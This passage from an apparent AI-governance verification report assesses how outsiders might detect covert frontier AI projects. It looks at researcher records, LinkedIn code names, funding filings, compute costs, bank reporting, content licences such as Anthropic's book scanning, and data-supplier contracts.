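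Such errors can make the count of people who never left China too low or too high. If OpenAlex merges a DeepSeek engineer who never left with a namesake at an American hospital, the engineer seems to have worked in the United States and is left out of the count. If it splits one person's papers between two profiles, a real period abroad may disappear, and the person may be wrongly included. Without checking individual careers, nobody can tell which kind of error has the larger effect here.

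Zhao and Chen (2025) tried to measure how common these errors are in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*. They took 900 scholars from each of China, the United States and Europe, used language models to help compile a list of each scholar's papers, and compared the lists with the databases. OpenAlex had more than one profile for 87 of the Chinese scholars and none for another 72. For the Americans, the figures were 54 and 108. In all three regions, OpenAlex profiles often contained papers by other people. The name Zhang Zhiguo, for example, was linked to three unrelated sets of institutions, probably those of three different people.

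Zhao and Chen blame part of the problem on pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Roman letters, which makes many different names look identical. In Clarivate, a commercial database, they found 40 identifiers that each covered more than one Chinese scholar, compared with 5 for Americans and 171 for Europeans. Pinyin cannot be the whole explanation, since the European figure is the highest. The reference list may also contain mistakes, because language models helped produce it.

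Databases also link researchers to the wrong institutions. This matters because funders and universities now routinely check whether researchers have links to organisations on government watch lists. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports that, of about 2.5 million affiliation entries attached to 192 listed organisations, 6,191 belonged to somebody else. One American company, Engineering-Physics, Inc., was linked to a Russian institute of engineering physics because the names were similar. The error rate was only a quarter of one per cent, but that is an average of about 32 wrong links per listed organisation, and each could cause trouble for an innocent researcher.

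OpenAlex warns that matching errors are worst for companies and small institutes, which have few publications and often have short names made of common words. Many AI start-ups fit that description. An organisation missing from the registry OpenAlex uses, as an unknown laboratory is likely to be, may produce no matches at all. OpenAlex advises analysts to treat a match as a reason to look at the original paper, where the full affiliation usually settles the question. Checking the papers is practical for a list of 200 names but much less so for 30,000.

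### Secret code names on LinkedIn

People sometimes reveal secret work because they want credit for it. After former US National Security Agency (NSA) contractor Edward Snowden leaked the agency's documents in 2013, it became clear that intelligence workers had been listing the code names of secret surveillance programmes on LinkedIn. According to Vice's *This database gathers the resumes of 27000 intelligence workers*, M. C. McGrath of the activist group Transparency Toolkit found some of these profiles himself, then thought of automating the search.

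The result was ICWATCH, a searchable collection of 27,094 résumés. According to the group's announcement, reposted by Forno (2015) in *ICWatch*, the search terms included known code words and the names of intelligence agencies and departments. In *Collect It All*, a talk at the 32C3 conference, McGrath said that some of the code words came from the Snowden documents. The profiles found this way contained code words new to the public, and anyone could then search for those too.

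Such a search works because a code name is distinctive. Hardly anyone outside American signals intelligence would claim experience with XKeyscore, an NSA system for searching internet traffic, so the word's appearance on a profile has a very high likelihood ratio. Experience of training neural networks has a low one, because people list it for all kinds of jobs. A covert AI programme might have its own distinctive vocabulary, such as the name of an internal tool, but outsiders would first have to learn one of these terms, perhaps through a leak like the one that led to ICWATCH.

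Profiles can also help to date a programme. iTnews, in *What LinkedIn says about NSA spy programs*, reported evidence that people were working on XKeyscore by some point between 2007 and 2009, years before the leak. But a profile that mentions a job in 2008 may have gone online in 2012. Lead time depends on when the entry first became visible, which the profile may not show.

ICWATCH could not include people who kept quiet about their work, and nobody knows what share of intelligence staff they made up. That share may be higher in a programme whose members know outsiders search LinkedIn.

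### Travel restrictions

A government that forbids certain engineers to travel abroad may reveal which people it considers important. Outsiders could learn of the ban from a complaint, or from a speaker who cancels a conference talk at the last minute. But the government may only fear that foreign companies will recruit its best engineers or that someone will question them about trade secrets. It could have the same fears about the staff of a well-known company with no hidden project. A cancelled talk is even more ambiguous, because the host country may have refused the speaker a visa.

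Travel restrictions would be more informative if they affected people with no obvious connection to frontier AI. For example, if the authorities suddenly stopped a mathematician at a provincial university and four former students who now work elsewhere from travelling, an analyst would have good reason to ask what the five had in common.

Access to official travel records does not solve the problem, as Peierls discovered. The service that asked for his help had a record of Heisenberg's visit but not of his departure, and it found Heisenberg's name on the list peculiar. Given the missing entry, the service should have checked with someone who knew where Heisenberg worked.

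### Proposals to monitor researchers directly

Governments might agree in a treaty to let verifiers interview researchers about their work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective and note that both have strong precedents. Scher suggests interviewing high-risk researchers to find out whether they have done banned research since the treaty took effect. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit.

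For companies that declare themselves to the verifiers, Scher also considers monitoring software on work devices and full-time outside auditors, similar to the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies might also have to submit regular statements, signed by perhaps five or more employees from different divisions, that no banned research is active or planned. To use interviews well, verifiers would need to know who the relevant researchers are and when they change jobs, which in effect means keeping a register of their employment.

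A repressive government could use such a register to stop researchers from emigrating, or to threaten the jobs of those who criticise it. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the risk is smaller than on the current trajectory. Democracies would also face a privacy problem. With the middle list in the earlier example, verifiers would question about 300 innocent people a year to find 32 members of a covert programme.

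Scher suggests several safeguards. A researcher's own country could oversee the interview, in case the foreign inspectors behave improperly. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. Software could analyse the data from work devices, so that inspectors would see less of it. Whistleblowers could remain anonymous, and they and their families could be promised asylum.

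Oversight of interviews could defeat their purpose, because few researchers would admit to working on their own government's covert programme in front of one of that government's officials. Asylum addresses this problem better, but only for people who can leave the country with their families. It also matters who decides what the software looks for, since a program that searches for banned research could probably also search for political opinions.

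Verifiers could limit the damage by asking companies for staff numbers first and names only if needed. A declared company would report how many people with each relevant skill it employs and how many have left, and an unexplained drop would justify asking who had left. Verifiers could not tell from the numbers alone that, for example, twelve people from six companies had all moved to the same town, so they would miss some of the groups that a full register would reveal. Starting with numbers would still probably be better, because states could add names later if the numbers proved inadequate, but they could not take names back from a government that had misused them.

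### If AI systems do most of the research

Hiring is a useful signal only as long as frontier AI needs people with rare skills, and Scher expects the balance between human and automated research to shift substantially within the next several years. The signal could fade long before AI systems do all the research. Suppose a covert project today would need twelve recruits from one laboratory, which normally loses three people a year from public view. Fifteen people would disappear that year, which would be hard to miss. If AI systems did three quarters of the work and the project shrank in proportion, it would need only three recruits, and six people would disappear. Among the 100 employers in the earlier example, about eight would lose six or more people by chance in an ordinary year.

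Automating research may not reduce a company's staff in proportion. A company whose researchers become four times as productive might keep them all and do more research. A published figure for how much of its research is automated would therefore be a poor guide to its hiring, especially if the figure counted routine coding tasks and difficult decisions equally.

Automating AI research could make some kinds of detection easier. If only a few people can direct large groups of AI systems that do research well, the list of people to watch becomes shorter, and each flag is more likely to be right. These systems also need chips, which may leave physical traces, although Scher warns that smaller models can run on consumer hardware and that anyone can copy them. Scher also notes that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people.

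Searches that find no unusual movement of researchers would lose the most value. Peierls could conclude from the lecture lists that Germany had no crash programme, because such a programme would have needed the physicists who were still teaching. A government with enough chips and a capable AI system might eventually run a large project while nearly all of the country's known researchers stayed in their usual jobs.

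## Capital raises, company filings and payments

A developer that replaces researchers with AI systems has to pay for more chips, so its spending may become easier to see as its hiring becomes harder to see. The evidence of that spending is scattered among public share-sale notices, the public accounts of listed companies, and payment records that only banks and governments can see. The public records appear anywhere from a few days to almost two years after an event.

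### What companies have to disclose

A company registry lists directors, but an investigator usually also wants to know who owns the company. Under the US Corporate Transparency Act, many companies had to report their real owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN has since weakened the law through an interim rule, according to Fenergo's *AML Regulatory Developments in 2026* (2026), a blog post by a compliance software company. In the United Kingdom, a private company must publish accounts but has 21 months from registration to file the first set, so a start-up could release a model after 18 months without having published any accounts.

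Private share sales can be seen sooner in the United States. Companies that sell shares without registering them often rely on an exemption called Regulation D, and must file a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that this period starts when the first investor makes an irrevocable commitment. Anyone can read the form on EDGAR, the SEC's online database. It names the directors and officers and gives the industry, the number of investors and the amount raised so far. It also shows how much of the money will go to insiders, but not how much will go to computing.

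Many companies never file a Form D. Hanley and Yu, in *Strategic Regulatory Non-Disclosure*, examined about 44,000 venture capital rounds from 2009 to 2019 and found no matching Form D for about 58% of them. Among the companies that filed within six months, about 80% met the 15-day deadline. High-tech and early-stage companies were less likely to file, which makes new AI developers harder to find this way. Companies were more likely to file if the round was large or the press had already covered them, so analysts are most likely to find filings from companies they probably already know about.

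Some of the missing companies may have used a different exemption that requires only a notice to state regulators. Hanley and Yu looked at rounds in which a Californian company sold shares to a Californian investor without filing a Form D, and found that more than half had no state notice either. Companies have reasons not to file. A filing tells competitors that they have money, and some venture funds have insisted that nobody file without their consent. The penalties are also light. A company that fails to file keeps its federal exemption, although the law firm BCLP's *SEC Enforcement Actions for Failure to File Form D* warns that state regulators may take action against it.

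A missing Form D is therefore weak evidence that a start-up has not raised venture capital. If an analyst put the chance that it had at 50%, finding no form would lower that only to about 37%. Even that drop may be too large, because Hanley and Yu took their rounds from a commercial database that relies on investor surveys, filings and news. Their sample leaves out any round that everyone involved kept quiet.

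The Form D filings that do exist are easy to misread. The Center on Rural Innovation's *Using SEC Form D to estimate venture capital* points out that the amount sold is a running total for the round, so adding up successive amendments counts the same money twice. Investment funds file the form too. Some of the money may also come through a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold a particular investment, and outsiders may not recognize its name. Alon-Beck and Livingstone's *Mythical Unicorns and How to Find Them* argues that these vehicles help highly valued start-ups raise large sums and stay private for longer.

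Private companies disclose much less than listed ones. In the United States, listed companies publish accounts every quarter and must report certain events, such as taking on a large debt, within four business days. But a technology company's total spending on data centres combines any model training with its cloud and advertising businesses. When a developer is private, a supplier's filings can sometimes provide the missing information. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks large chip-rental contracts and estimates the hourly chip price each implies. In *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), it also describes a common arrangement in which a large cloud company signs the contract and resells the computing to an AI laboratory. Someone who read only the supplier's filings would then identify the cloud company as the customer and miss the laboratory.

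State investment funds follow no common disclosure rule. Norway's publishes a list of its holdings, while others publish little beyond a total. An investment by one of these less open funds may become public only if the company that received it has to disclose its shareholders.

### What $1 billion buys

If a filing shows that a company has raised $1 billion, an analyst can estimate the most computing it could buy. Suppose the company spends everything on renting Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, which gives it 500 million chip-hours. During training, an H100 might perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its theoretical peak. The total is then:

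500 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second ≈ 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Two dollars an hour is now too low a price to assume for renting an H100. SemiAnalysis, which sells price data and helps arrange rentals, found that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By 16 October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, $1 billion buys about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The median advertised price was $3.53, which would reduce the figure to 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but SemiAnalysis cautions that advertised prices are a poor guide because most customers negotiate long contracts privately.

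For comparison, Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put the largest training run known in July 2025, for xAI's Grok 3, at about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Later models may well have used more. The same arithmetic gives the cost of smaller amounts of computation:

| Computation | What it was enough for | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | Developing many of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 | about 700 | $1,900 |
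| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Training one of the most powerful models of 2024 | 7 million | $19 million |
| 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Training Grok 3 | 280 million | $760 million |

Financial records can help to find large training runs, but they are close to useless for finding the research that makes later runs more efficient. A $1,900 payment to a cloud provider for such research would attract nobody's attention.

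A company that raised $1 billion would be very unlikely to spend it all on one run, because it also has to pay its staff, buy data and serve its customers. Berg and Ho note that working up to a very large run also takes time, as it involves scaling experiments and "derisking runs", which test whether the full-sized run is likely to work. Computing contracts complicate the estimate further. AI laboratories often sign for four or five years, so much of the money may pay for computing that the company will not use until long after its next model.

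If, for illustration, the company spends 60% of its money on computing and uses a fifth of that for its largest run, the run would come to about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly a sixth of the estimate for Grok 3. An analyst who assumed that all the money went into training would overestimate the size of the run by a factor of about eight.

The $1 billion is not a firm upper limit either, because the company may have revenue or an investor may supply computing directly. Newer chips can also do more work for each dollar, although their prices have been rising quickly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that rents for Nvidia's H200 had climbed 160% since January 2026, compared with 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. An analyst therefore needs to know when the company bought its computing as well as how much it raised.

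### Money that a search for funding rounds would miss

Some developers never need outside investors. xAI filed notices when it sold shares, but DeepSeek drew on its founder's hedge fund and had no comparable round to report. A developer can also get money from elsewhere in its corporate group. Elon Musk said in 2026 that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy chips and expand its AI data centres. A sum that large is easy to notice, but a smaller transfer within a large group might appear only in a consolidated total, if at all.

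State budgets create a similar gap, and a ministry may also classify the spending or pass it through a front company. Outsiders might still find a public tender or notice a supplier's unexplained sales, but a project that used only computers the state already owned would produce neither.

Searching for funding rounds also turns up many companies that train no frontier models. A start-up can raise hundreds of millions of dollars to build a product on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and its Form D may look the same as a frontier developer's. Payments would help separate the two, because a company that mostly pays another developer for access to a model is probably not training a rival to it.

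Chip rental is more ambiguous, because a company may be running somebody else's open model for its customers. SemiAnalysis places product companies and smaller AI laboratories in the same market segment, where most contracts run one to three years. Contracts of four or five years are stronger evidence, since AI laboratories dominate that segment. These deals are often for 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Few product companies would need that much, though a large cloud company would.

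### Following the payments

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* describes international anti-money-laundering standards that require banks to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report reasonable suspicions of crime to a national financial intelligence agency. These reports give the agency information that it could not find in public filings.

Wasil and colleagues suggest using the same mechanisms to verify an AI agreement. Governments could require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and monitor payments to known chip makers, then compare the results with customs data. For example, a furniture importer might suddenly pay $40 million to a server distributor. Its bank would report the payment, and the agency would look for a matching shipment. If customs had recorded the servers at the importer's warehouse, inspectors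 could begin their inquiries there. If customs had no record of them, the agency would need to investigate the discrepancy, which would not by itself establish a violation.

As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report led investigators to uncover an international bribery scheme and seize more than $100 million. The case shows that a single report can expose a complicated scheme, but it gives little indication of how many schemes the banks missed. As in any screening for rare cases, most alerts would concern innocent buyers.

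Scher and Thiergart rate financial intelligence as highly feasible and ready in less than a year. They reason that AI projects are very expensive, so a covert one might leave a substantial money trail. But their entry is only a few lines long and cites only Wasil and colleagues, so it adds little independent support. They seem right that governments could start quickly, because the agencies and reporting systems already exist. Neither paper estimates what share of covert projects financial intelligence would find.

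The share of a project's payments that other governments could see would depend heavily on whose banks it used. Wasil and colleagues class financial intelligence as a method that doesn't require the suspected state's permission, and name shell companies as a way to evade it. A more basic difficulty arises when the violator is a government, because its own financial intelligence agency receives its banks' reports and can withhold them. Other governments would see mainly the payments that crossed borders or passed through banks under their control. Such monitoring could therefore detect a state's purchases of foreign chips, but would largely miss payments to domestic manufacturers in its own currency.

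Even a cooperative government would have to combine information from several banks, because each bank sees only its own customers. The United States is moving towards more sharing for other reasons. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes new guidance on how financial institutions can share information. The guidance is part of a wider effort against fraud and threats to national security.

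An informal proposal from 2026 would adapt anti-money-laundering methods using only public sources. It would connect company ownership with import records, government contracts, building permits, electricity use and job adverts, in the hope of finding projects that could not be identified from any single record. This could help when several companies are buying for the same project. If a treaty required reports of AI hardware purchases above $10 million, two companies that spent $9.5 million each would not have to report, though together they could pay for a training run on the scale of 2024's most powerful models. An analyst who found that the companies shared an owner and a building could add their purchases together.

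The proposal is only an outline, and the comparison with money laundering has limits. Laundering is illegal in every relevant country, whereas buying chips quickly and in large quantities is normal business for many companies. Until a treaty made some purchases illegal or reportable, the system would have no clear violation to detect. Public records would also omit the payments themselves, and access to payment data is the main advantage of the banking version.

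### Could a government hide a national project?

Spending on a much larger scale ought to be easier to see. Berg and Ho estimate how big a US government project could become if it received the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks. That would be 0.4% to 0.8%, or about $122 billion to $244 billion a year. They calculate that by the end of 2027 such a project could have computing power equal to 27 million H100s and complete a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, about 500 times the size of Grok 3's. They assume ample money and political support, and leave open how secret the project would be.

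Someone watching only total national spending on AI hardware could miss a government project. Berg and Ho forecast that US customers were already on course to buy about $230 billion of AI hardware a year, close to the upper end of their range. A government that took over those purchases would barely change the total.

Companies would notice if a secret government project took their chips. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. If the government had taken most of it, laboratories and cloud companies would have had to cancel contracts and explain the lost revenue to their shareholders. Trying to buy additional chips instead would have pushed up prices in a market that many people follow closely. A secret project of this size therefore seems very hard to sustain in the United States. The government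 might more easily hide the project's purpose, for example by presenting it as a computing service for scientists.

A project costing 1% of the higher budget, or $2.4 billion a year, would be easier to hide. A large state could probably fit it into a classified defence budget. At the October 2026 rental price, that money would buy about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year, roughly three times the estimate for Grok 3.

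## Content licences and human-data contracts

A state that hid $2.4 billion of computing in its defence budget would still need training data. Whoever sells that data learns something about the buyer's plans, but outsiders usually hear of a purchase only if one side announces it, a listed seller reports the income, or a lawsuit forces the buyer to produce documents.

### What developers buy

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Much of this text comes from the web. Developers may add newspaper archives, academic journals and books, sometimes by buying printed copies and scanning them.

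The model then learns to give useful answers in a stage called fine-tuning. People write good answers for it to imitate, so a developer that wants its model to answer medical questions might pay doctors to write some. Other workers pick the better of two answers. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then uses its predictions to score the main model's answers during further training.

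In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and receives a reward when it succeeds. The practice environment might be a copy of an accounting program with a month of invoices to enter. A checking program then rewards the attempts in which the accounts balance. Developers can build such environments themselves or buy them.

Every one of these purchases can also make sense for a company that trains no frontier model.

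| Purchase | Main use | What would point to a frontier model | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and media archives, scanned books | Pretraining | Very large volume on every subject | A search engine or digital library |
| Live access to news | Answering users' questions | Very little | A search product built on another company's model |
| Expert-written answers | Fine-tuning | Experts from many unrelated fields | Adapting an open model for one profession |
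| Preference ratings | Fine-tuning | Large, repeated orders on many topics | Improving a customer-service chatbot |
| Practice environments | Reinforcement learning | Many kinds of software and task | Training an agent for one product |

The range of data and expertise a company buys is probably better evidence of frontier development than any single purchase. A maker of legal software needs court judgments and lawyers. If it also hires chemists, poets and Portuguese translators, it is either training a general-purpose model or serving an unusually wide range of clients.

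Prices can help an analyst estimate how much data was sold. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) reports that the picture library Freepik sold about 200 million images to unnamed AI firms for around $6 million. It also reports that OpenAI and Meta bought unpublished video from online creators at $1 to $4 a minute, for about $5 million in total. At those prices, the two companies got between 21,000 and 83,000 hours of video. That much footage suggests it was bought for training rather than display, but a company might use it to train a video generator instead of a general-purpose model.

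These sums are small beside the cost of computing. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) compiled 73 publicly known data deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* and found $677.3 million in disclosed payments. Renting enough chips for a training run the size of Grok 3's would cost about $760 million. The comparison is rough, because 57 of the 73 entries gave no amount and some of the others were annual fees. Even so, someone reading a large company's accounts would be unlikely to notice its data purchases.

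### Which developers appear in lists of deals

Published lists of content licences differ widely in their totals. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), from Media and the Machine, a newsletter about the trade, counted 91 public deals by June 2026. Two months earlier, *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) had put the number at about 280. The lists also differ in what they include. Four of the 73 entries in Jia and colleagues' list are lawsuits, and two are hospital agreements that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made in 2016 and 2017. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, covers mainly news publishers and listed 41 agreements by the end of May 2026.

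Counting both lists by buyer, and leaving out the lawsuits, gives these totals:

| Buyer | Jia and colleagues | Press Gazette |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | 17 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 6 | 2 |
| Meta | 2 | 3 |
| Amazon | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 3 | 5 |
| Mistral | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 |
| Any Chinese developer | 0 | 0 |
| Unnamed buyer | 11 | 0 |

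Of six developers well known for their work on large models, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in both lists, while Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek appear in neither, a hit rate of 50%. xAI may have had less need to buy data because it belongs to the same corporate group as the social network X, which has its own archive of posts.

The false-alarm rate depends on which companies the analyst is watching. Most companies have never licensed a newspaper archive, so a licence distinguishes AI companies from the rest well, but frontier developers from other AI companies much less well. For example, Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, has more agreements on Press Gazette's list than Google or Meta.

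Suppose that 20% of AI companies without a frontier programme have a public licence. Finding a licence would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which would raise a 50% probability that a company is a frontier developer to 71%. Finding none would lower that 50% only to 38%. It would hardly lower the probability of a covert programme, because a developer hiding its programme would not announce its licences.

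Licences have also tended to appear late. An analyst relying on them would have identified OpenAI and Meta long after both were widely known to be developing frontier models. Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)* dates OpenAI's agreement with the Associated Press to July 2023, four months after the company released GPT-4. Media and the Machine found no public deals for 2022. Meta had released several generations of its Llama models when its only licence with a news publisher was with Reuters, according to Digiday, a trade publication about media and marketing. It signed several more in late 2025.

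### Deals that nobody announces

The public lists probably cover a small part of the market. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* describes the main agreements between AI companies and publishers as confidential. JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, told Media and the Machine that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. With 91 public deals, that would mean roughly 4,500 to 9,100 private ones. This is one person's guess, and nobody outside the trade can check it.

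Some deals become public only after a delay, and for reasons unrelated to the buyer. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sells AI companies fast, convenient access to its articles. *Wikimedia Foundation Strikes Deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* reports that when the foundation announced new agreements with Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity, it also disclosed existing ones with Amazon and Meta.

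Publicly traded publishers have a reason to tell investors about licensing income, but they may withhold the customer's name. Jia and colleagues' list includes a $65 million sale by the academic publisher Taylor & Francis to an undisclosed buyer, and $44 million that Wiley, another publisher, expected from a "large tech company". An analyst can tell from such figures that somebody is buying academic text in quantity, which may be reason enough to look for the buyer. Other sources sometimes give the name. Jia and colleagues name no buyer for a deal with the book publisher HarperCollins, but Open Data Labs names Microsoft.

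### Training, search and settlements

A display licence lets a chatbot show summaries, quotations and links. Training on the same articles may require separate permission, and the parties do not always disclose whether the developer obtained it. According to Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, the announcement of the Guardian's deal with OpenAI did not mention training rights. Digiday reports that OpenAI's three-year agreement with the news site Axios covers ChatGPT answers that link to the original articles. OpenAI also paid for four local newsrooms, which suggests that it wanted publishers' goodwill as well as their text.

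A company may need news articles for its product without training models on them. Press Gazette reports that when lawyers for the Chicago Tribune's owner challenged Perplexity, Perplexity's lawyers replied that it did not train any models on the group's content. The newspaper disputed other parts of the reply and sued. If Perplexity's account is right, its decisions to sign or refuse news licences would not be evidence about its model training.

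Display and live access are becoming the main purpose of public deals. Media and the Machine counted 2 such deals in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected that they would make up 34 of 36 new deals in 2026. If the projection is close, a new public licence will usually be evidence that a company has an AI product to supply with content, which outsiders can see by using the product.

A training licence does not show that the buyer is a frontier developer either. Open Data Labs marks seven buyers of pictures and video from the image library Shutterstock as using them for training. They are Meta, LG, Nvidia, OpenAI, Apple, Amazon and a smaller developer called Reka, and not all seven can reasonably be called frontier developers.

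Other licences result from lawsuits. Wolff, Sholder and Safran (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe collaboration between rights holders and AI developers as arguably the natural way to resolve copyright disputes. Their examples include Warner Music Group's licensing deal with the song generator Udio. Such a settlement may cover data that a developer used years earlier, so the licence date is a poor guide to when training took place.

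### Anthropic's secret book purchases

Anthropic had bought millions of books before the public knew about it. In 2024 a group of authors sued the company for using their work without permission. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, June 2025) described how Anthropic had built its library. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, and it had bought printed books, torn off the bindings and scanned every page. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* puts the number of pirated books at over seven million.

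The court unsealed further documents in January 2026. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) quotes the Washington Post's account of Project Panama, an internal plan to scan all the books in the world. The plan included the sentence "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Anthropic expanded the project in early 2024 and spent tens of millions of dollars on it within about a year, according to the same Post article as quoted in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up's plan to scan and dispose of millions*. The filings ran to more than 4,000 pages. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

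The project used many outside suppliers. Anthropic bought the books from distributors and retailers, and Euronews' *Project Panama* (2026) reports that the leftover paper went to recycling plants. A bookseller would have noticed a very large order, and a recycler would have noticed a great many loose pages, but neither would necessarily have known that the customer wanted to train a language model.

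In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to acquire the books. An analyst who noticed the hire could have guessed its purpose. Turvey made some inquiries about licences but let the conversations with publishers lapse, according to the judge's order as reported in Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case*. Publishers he had contacted would have known that Anthropic wanted books, but might reasonably have concluded that it had lost interest.

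A developer in this position has good financial reasons to avoid licences. The HarperCollins deal cost the buyer $5,000 a book, so a million books on the same terms would cost $5 billion. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars to buy and scan millions of printed books. The judge accepted that training on books was fair use, which means US copyright law allowed it without the authors' permission. Unless a higher court disagrees in another case, American developers have even less need to sign licences that outsiders could count.

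The lawsuit was much more useful for showing what Anthropic had done than for identifying it as a developer, since Anthropic was already selling its Claude models when Project Panama expanded and the plaintiffs needed to know whom to sue. Disclosure was also slow. The purchases became public more than a year after they began, and the plan's name nearly two years after. The method depends on an independent court that can make a company hand over its documents, so it would rarely work against a government's own covert programme. For a known company in a country with such courts, though, it can provide evidence that a treaty verifier could show to others, because the documents are authentic and the company has had a chance to challenge them.

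The court record also shows why purchases are an imperfect guide to training. Anthropic kept its scanned books as a permanent general-purpose library, including some it had decided not to train on, so an estimate of the size of its training data based on the number of books it bought would have been too high.

### What data suppliers learn about their customers

Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor find people to write and grade answers for AI developers. The supplier has to know what expertise the developer wants, how many people it needs, what counts as a good answer and when the work is due. A request for 200 tax accountants, for example, would almost certainly reveal an interest in tax, even if the developer concealed the name of its next model.

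A supplier with several customers can also compare their orders. If three developers separately order difficult programming problems in the same month, and one asks for ten times as many as the others, the supplier can tell that coding has become a priority across the industry and that one company is spending much more on it. None of the three developers has this information about its rivals.

The supplier's ownership therefore matters to its customers. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta. Google, then Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to take its work elsewhere. A customer can't easily check what its supplier passes on to an investor, even though owning nearly half of the supplier doesn't give the investor a right to see other customers' orders. The customer may also not want to pay for a competitor's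 growth.

Suppliers also employ many temporary workers, who read the instructions and can talk about them. One worker may see only a few tasks under a code name and not know which developer they are for. Someone who gathered descriptions from several workers could compare the tasks and guess the developer. A breach of the supplier's files would reveal more, because it could expose many customers' projects at once.

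Expert contracts probably reveal more than the other purchases about what a known developer is trying to achieve. Under the draft treaty, for instance, inspectors would have good reason to ask why a company had hired 50 virologists to write laboratory problems if it claimed only to be serving its existing chatbot. The company might say it was testing whether the chatbot refused dangerous requests, which also requires virologists. The inspectors would need to see the tasks to judge that answer, because problems written for a safety test can also be used for training.

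A verifier could ask the suppliers to report large orders from AI developers, much as banks report suspicious payments. This would take fewer inspectors than interviewing thousands of researchers. It would work only where suppliers were required to report, and a developer could avoid being reported by hiring the experts itself.

A developer that orders practice environments that copy a hospital's booking system probably wants a model that can do hospital office work. The order is weaker evidence of the model's size, because a small company training an existing open model for hospitals would order the same environments.

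### Developing a model without buying data

A government can get data without a commercial supplier. It can order hospitals, universities and state publishers to hand over their records, and assign public employees to grade a model's answers. Outsiders might see only a few officials with unfamiliar duties.

In China, local labelling industries also have open state support. The National Data Administration named seven cities as data-labelling bases in 2024. Workers label medical scans and street scenes for driverless cars as well as text for chatbots, so a centre's existence is poor evidence of any particular project. Sudden demand for physicists or senior programmers at a centre that normally labels traffic photographs would be more informative. But a developer could also hide its order more easily at a base that serves many customers, particularly if a state body placed the order on its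 behalf.

Free data can replace many purchases too. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2 from 8 million documents linked from popular Reddit posts. For GPT-3 it added two collections of books, one of them pirated, and became less open about its sources. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes Common Corpus, a large collection of pre-vetted text, as a way for smaller firms to train without proprietary data. A university course could also download it, so a download would not by itself indicate a covert programme.

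Expert-written answers are harder to find for free, but a model can generate some of the answers a developer needs. In programming, for example, a developer can have a model write thousands of solutions, run each against a set of tests and keep those that pass, which avoids paying people to grade them. Model-generated training material is called synthetic data, and Jia and colleagues note that developers already train models on a mixture of human and synthetic data. A developer without a good model of its own can start from an open one, or query a rival's and risk the owner noticing.

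Synthetic data works less well for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as judging whether a diplomatic assessment is wise or a new experiment is worth doing. Developers may therefore keep paying people for these judgements after they stop paying for programming exercises, where a test can show whether the code runs. Outsiders would then have fewer contracts to find, but the remaining ones would be more informative about what a developer's models still could not do.

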